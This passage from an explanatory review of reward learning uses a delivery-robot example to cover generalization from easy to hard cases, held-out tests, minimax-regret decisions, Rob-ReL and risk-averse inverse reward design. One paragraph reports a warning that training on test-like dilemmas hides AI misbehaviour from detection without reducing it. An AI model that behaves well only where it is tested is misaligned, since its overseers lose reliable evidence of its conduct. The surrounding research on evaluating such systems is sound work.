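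Some of this loss may not be a mistake. HelpSteer3 records the preferences of several human annotators, while UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4's evaluations, so the two sets of preferences may reflect different standards. The prompts and reply styles also differ, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

A further experiment gave some support to the argument from learned priors. A strong model learned from a weaker model's labels, with a penalty for moving far from the strong model's original internal representations. The penalty usually helped. For a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, it raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, though for a Qwen model in the same test it lowered accuracy from 59.4 to 56.8 percent. The usual improvement suggests that the original representations contain something useful about preferences in general.

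The choice of questions still matters when the representations are good. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a Llama model's representations fixed and fitted a linear reward function to 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. On UltraFeedback's test comparisons, two of these reward functions did worse than a third, even though they had learned reasonably large differences in reward. The paper attributes this to their training comparisons being less connected to those in the test. Four datasets are too few to establish this firmly, but the result fits the paper's theory.

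### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

People can judge a one-minute recording more reliably than an eight-hour one, so designers would like to train on easy cases and rely on the result for hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, using questions with known answers. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had done on each question. They then trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Some models ended up worse than before training.

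Earlier work was more optimistic. According to Kordi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Hase and others found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. In the same year, Sun and others found that reward models can generalize from easy to hard tasks even when the models that write the answers don't.

The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small problems improved performance on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning.

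The studies also define difficulty differently. The earlier ones relied at least partly on human standards, such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found to be a poor guide to difficulty for models. In a benchmark of mathematics problems, for example, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. Kordi and colleagues see the use of human standards as a weakness of the earlier studies, but those standards are the relevant ones for oversight, which is limited by what people can judge. A case that is too hard for people may be easy for the model, in which case training on cases that people can judge may work better than Kordi and colleagues' results suggest.

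A change in form can be harder to overcome than a change in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* reports that training on a procedure in one representation barely helped, and sometimes hurt, when the same procedure appeared in another, although a two-stage curriculum helped considerably. Questions about values can differ from those used in training in both ways. A question about an eight-hour recording is a harder version of a familiar one, while a question about a street without homes separates two features that always occurred together in training. All these experiments used tasks with correct answers, and Kordi and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to areas where reliable labels are hard to get.

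### What held-out tests can establish

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) follows common practice and measures generalization by accuracy on comparisons that were not in the training data. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score. Because someone must first choose a reply in each pair, this kind of test can't include comparisons that nobody can judge, so it can't directly measure success on cases excluded by the limits on what can be asked.

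Testing on a randomly held-out part of the data reveals even less. If designers in the district hold back a tenth of the owner's answers, the weights (3, −2, −1) and (1, −2, 1) will predict those answers equally well, because the held-back questions have the same unlearnable direction as the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that high average accuracy can also hide systematic failure on some prompts or for a minority of the people giving feedback. Once developers optimize a system against the reward model, the system may produce kinds of replies that were rare in the comparisons, so the reward model's accuracy on the original data no longer applies.

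Designers can learn more by deliberately creating a gap. They would choose a value they can ask about, leave out all the questions that separate it from other values, train on the rest, and ask the questions they left out. In a town with varied streets, for example, they could train only on shortcuts that pass one home for each ten minutes saved, then check what the model predicts for a street without homes. A wrong prediction would be clear evidence against relying on the prior for gaps of this kind.

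Successes are weaker evidence, because each hidden value counts only once, however many questions designers ask about it. If a model gets 30 out of 30 hidden values right, designers can be 95 percent confident that it fails on less than 10 percent of similar values. But values that people really can't be asked about may not be similar to the hidden ones. If people can't be asked about a situation because it is new or too complex to follow, they have probably written little about it, so the model's prior may be weakest where designers need it most.

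A test also becomes less useful once developers train on it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Even without such training, they would not treat Claude Opus 4.5's zero rate of misbehaviour on their dilemmas as a guarantee of safety elsewhere. Good results justify more trust in similar situations, but untested situations may still call for the cautious decision rules in the next section.

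Some questions that nobody can answer today will become answerable. The city may build a street without homes, or customers may find out after a year how they feel about a delivery policy. If designers record the model's predictions beforehand, they can compare them with what people say then. This would test the prior on questions that really were unanswerable when the model made its predictions, although designers would have to wait for the results.

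## Acting when several sets of values fit the answers

A robot usually has to act before such results come in. Suppose the city opens a street without homes while the owner is away. A shortcut along it saves ten minutes, the same as the old shortcut past one home, and the robot has to pick a route before anyone can ask the owner.

The district's answers fix the weight on damage at −2 and the sum of the weights on time and privacy at 2. If the designers also assume that every weight lies between −3 and 3, the consistent set (all reward functions that fit the answers) has the weights (3 + s, −2, −1 − s) for s from −4 to 0. The old route is worth 2 for every s. The new route is worth 3 + s, which ranges from −1 to 3.

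*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of research on choosing policies from data, distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from ordinary uncertainty, which a large enough sample would remove.

### Minimizing the worst loss

Most reward-learning methods pick one reward function from the consistent set and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives designers no idea how much they might lose. They propose a different procedure:

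1. Turn each piece of feedback into a constraint on the reward function, and keep the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints.
2. Define a loss L(r, x) for the intended use, which measures how much choosing x would cost if r were the true reward function.
3. Find the largest loss that each choice could cause within the consistent set, and make the choice for which this is smallest.

They call the loss that remains the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use:

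uninformativeness = min over x of (max over consistent r of L(r, x))

When the robot chooses a route, the loss is the value of the best available route minus the value of the chosen one. Economists call this regret, and the rule in step 3 is then minimax regret. A simpler rule, maximin, picks the route with the highest worst-case value. Here both rules choose the old route:

| Route | Value if s = −4 | Value if s = 0 | Worst value | Largest regret |
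|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, past one home | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| New, past no homes | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |

The owner's true weights correspond to s = 0, so the new route is better by 1. The cautious choice therefore loses 1, which the designers knew in advance was the most it could lose.

They can reduce the largest regret by dividing trips between the routes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives a formula for the best division, taken from earlier work by the economist Charles Manski. Here, the formula gives the new route 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, of the trips. The average regret per trip is then at most 0.75 for any weights that fit the answers. If the robot makes only one trip, it can choose at random, taking the new route with probability 1/4. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that with two options and real ambiguity, some mixture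 is always better than either option alone under minimax regret. Under maximin, the robot would still take the old route on every trip.

### Why the intended use matters

The same answers can be fully informative for one purpose and nearly useless for another:

| What the designers want to do | Best choice | Uninformativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the old route and staying put | Old route | 0 |
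| Choose one route for all trips | Old route | 1 |
| Divide trips between the routes | A quarter on the new route | 0.75 per trip |
| Estimate the weight on privacy | 1 | 2 |

The weight on privacy could be anything from −1 to 3, so an estimate of 1 is wrong by at most 2. That estimate is still the best one if the designers know that the weight is either −1 or 3, even though no such owner has a weight of 1. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the safest reward function to report need not belong to the consistent set.

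Under the stricter test from an earlier section, ambiguity is harmless if all consistent reward functions lead to the same decision. Lazzati and Metelli's measure also identifies disagreements too small to matter. In a version of their example, one action is worth 1 under the first reward function and 0.9 under the second, while another is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The two functions favour different actions, yet always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest mixing the actions equally, but this would lose 0.5 if the first reward function were true. The best mixture takes the first action about 91 percent of the time and loses at most about 0.09.

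### Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It accepts comparisons of trajectories, comparisons of policies, and demonstrations that fall short of the best behaviour by no more than a known amount. It then computes the largest (M) and smallest (m) difference in return between the two policies under any reward function consistent with this feedback. It reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as its estimate and half the range, (M − m)/2, as the uninformativeness.

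Rob-ReL has two proven guarantees, which hold with high probability. The error of its estimate is at most the true uninformativeness plus ε, and the uninformativeness it reports is within ε of the true value. The number of recorded trajectories needed for each policy grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes at most about four times as much data. More recordings reduce only ε, so designers who want to reduce the uninformativeness itself need feedback that rules out more reward functions.

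The guarantee also depends on every constraint being true. Rob-ReL treats each comparison as proof that the chosen option is at least as good as the other. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, however, the owner turns down the short cut 12 percent of the time, and one such mistake would exclude the owner's true weights from the consistent set.

Their experiment illustrates the calculation on a simulated three-lane road. A fictional person, Alice, values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, given one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. The true difference was 0.39. The reward functions consistent with the feedback gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82. A method that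 picked an arbitrary consistent reward function could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the six pieces of feedback did not settle which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the experiment did not test how well it works with limited data.

### Discarding options that are always worse

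Whatever rule designers use, they can first discard any option that is worse than another under every consistent reward function. They lose nothing by doing this, but they have to compare options in pairs rather than by their overall ranges of value. Suppose the robot could also drive carelessly along the new street and damage one parcel. That trip is worth between −3 and 1, which overlaps with the range of −1 to 3 for driving carefully. But the careless trip is worth 2 less for every s, so the robot should never make it.

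*Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering* (Han, 2019) applies this idea to public policy by calculating bounds on the difference between each pair of policies. In a simulated example with eight policies, this leaves two that could be best. Han also used data on disadvantaged people in the United States to study who should receive a high school diploma and job training. The data gave only a partial ranking of the policies, but that ranking was enough to conclude that the best policy gives the training only to people with low earnings.

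### Averaging over a prior

Lazzati and Metelli plan for the worst case because they assume no probabilities over the consistent set. Designers who assign probabilities can instead choose the option with the highest average value. If they treat all values of s from −4 to 0 as equally likely, the new route is worth 1 on average and the robot takes the old one. The language model in the previous section, which had learned from text how much most owners value time, estimated the weight on time at about 2.94. With that prior, the robot takes the new route and serves the owner well.

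Averaging takes little computation and keeps far-fetched reward functions from having too much influence. It fails when the prior is wrong along an unlearnable direction, because no answer to a permitted question will correct the error. It can also lead a robot to accept a small risk of disaster. An option with a 99 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 percent chance of losing 50 has an average value of 0.49, so a robot that maximizes the average would choose it over doing nothing.

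### Risk-averse planning

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for helping robots avoid such risks. It treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants in the environments they had in mind. In the paper's example, the designer thinks only of dirt, grass and a target, and the robot later encounters lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot doesn't rely on the weight it was given. Instead, it samples many plausible sets of weights and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them.

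In simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava when one of its features indicated lava. It also did well when it had raw sensor readings but no such feature. The task was much harder when a classifier that could recognize only the three familiar terrains labelled the ground first, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot like this would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They also found that worst-case planning depends on what counts as zero. The delivery robot shows how much this can matter:

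| What counts as zero | Worst value, old route | Worst value, new route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | 2 | −1 | Old |
| The old route | 0 | −3 | Old |
| The new route | −1 | 0 | New |

The owner's preferences are the same in every row, so this choice should not depend on the reference point. Minimax regret avoids the problem because it uses only differences between the available options. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a successor to the 2017 method, still includes comparison with a baseline as one way to plan, so its users have to choose that baseline carefully.

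A less extreme approach is to maximize the average reward over the worst 10 percent of cases. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this lowers performance in 100 random grids of 64 squares, after five short demonstrations in each. They compared their method for estimating which rewards are plausible with a slower, more accurate one. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches the best behaviour under the true reward. The last two columns can exceed 100 because some plausible rewards offer more than the true one.

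| Reward estimate and planning goal | True reward | Average over plausible rewards | Average in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower method, overall average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Slower method, worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| New method, overall average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| New method, worst 10% | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With the slower method, caution lowered the average score by about 4 points and raised the worst-case score by about 2. With the new method, it lowered the average by nearly 17 points and gave almost no improvement in the worst cases, which suggests that risk-averse planning needs an accurate picture of the unlikely cases. The last row resembles the new street in the district. The best policy looked reckless because it did not avoid squares that the demonstrations revealed little about.

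### Staying with what the feedback covers

Designers could also restrict the robot to options whose value is the same under every reward function that fits the answers. In the district, it would keep using the old short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a less strict version, in which the robot measured rewards relative to its typical behaviour in training. This reference point worked better than the others they tried, probably because the training and test maps were so similar that a familiar kind of path usually existed.

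By avoiding new options, the robot misses out on their extra value, which for this owner is 1 on every trip. The rule also gives no guidance when the familiar options disappear, for example because the city closes the old street. The robot can always stay at the depot, but that is worth 0 under all the weights only if the designers' list of features includes everything that matters. If the parcel contains urgent medicine and nobody listed the harm from a late delivery, staying at the depot could be the worst choice.

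### Asking a person

The robot could instead keep using the old route until the owner returns, and then ask. While it waits, it loses at most 1 per trip compared with taking the new route, whereas it would lose at least 2 per trip by staying at the depot.

The answer might still be a slip, since an owner with the true weights would pick the new route only 73 percent of the time. If the robot acts on a single answer, its expected regret is the difference in value between the routes multiplied by the probability of a slip, d/(1 + eᵈ). This is never more than about 0.28 per trip, compared with 0.75 for the best mixture without asking. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the value the owner loses to the interruption is less than about 0.47 for each trip the answer will guide. A question that settles hundreds of trips will easily meet this condition, but a robot that asks before every trip may not.

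Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, show how to find a useful question. In one example, a customer forgets to tell a flight-booking assistant that she dislikes overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one in training. The method has her choose between two reward functions, one that would lead the assistant to book an overnight flight for $6 and one that would lead it to book a daytime flight for $8. She picks the second, so the assistant learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. With simulated users, even asking them to choose from small, random sets of reward functions led to better behaviour than the original method after as few as five questions.

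This works because the customer can judge both flights. Deferring to a person has the same limits as asking any other question. It fills gaps left because nobody thought to ask, but it doesn't help if the person can't understand the options or can't answer in time. An owner who has to approve a plan too complex to follow may approve whatever the robot recommends.

### When every option could be terrible

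Suppose the old street is closed, the medicine is urgent, and every option, including waiting, is worth −50 under some consistent weights. Maximin then ranks all the options equally. If the same weights make every option worth −50, minimax regret still gives useful guidance. Every option has zero regret under those weights, so the choice depends on the other consistent weights.

If different weights make different options terrible, every option may have a large regret. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no robust solution in this sense. Designers then have to collect more feedback or settle for something weaker than a worst-case guarantee. They could, for instance, compare how likely each disaster is, or prefer an option that the robot can abandon halfway. They should not call the result safe merely because an algorithm minimized the worst loss. Reporting the uninformativeness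 would show that even the best choice could be very bad.

### Reporting what each assumption adds

Manski (2026), in *Manski Acceptance speech Frontiers Award 18th edition*, says that data and credible assumptions together often fail to reveal which of two policies is better. He works on partial identification, the study of what data can establish when they leave a range of answers open. Manski recommends that researchers first report what follows from assumptions weak enough to be credible, and then what more they could conclude from stronger, less credible ones. For the delivery robot, such a report might look like this, with each row adding an assumption to those above it:

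| Assumption | Range of s | Value of the new route | Largest regret, old route | Largest regret, new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights lie between −3 and 3 | −4 to 0 | −1 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Saving time is never bad | −3 to 0 | 0 to 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Filming a home is never good | −1 to 0 | 2 to 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Filming a home is at least a quarter as bad as damaging a parcel | −0.5 to 0 | 2.5 to 3 | 1 | 0 |

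The third assumption settles the choice because it leaves only weights under which the new route is at least as good as the old one, so the designers need no rule for handling ambiguity. The fourth adds only that the new route is better by at least 0.5. If one owner in twenty likes to appear on camera, the third assumption is wrong for that owner, and the robot could lose up to 2 per trip by relying on it.

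The table also helps show that the first assumption favours the old route, although it looks neutral. Since the weights on time and privacy add up to 2, the old route's largest regret equals the strongest dislike of filming that the designers consider possible, and the new route's equals the strongest liking. Limiting all weights to between −3 and 3 allows a liking of 3 but a dislike of only 1, because a stronger dislike would require a weight on time above 3. If the designers allowed weights on time of up to 5, both largest regrets would be 3 and the routes would tie.

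In the town with two equally short routes, the same limits would make a robot using either maximin or minimax regret drive past two homes rather than none, though the owner prefers the route past none. Under the first assumption, the route past two homes is worth between 1 and 5, and the route past none is worth between −1 and 3. Once the designers assume that filming is never good, the route past none is at least as good under all the remaining weights.
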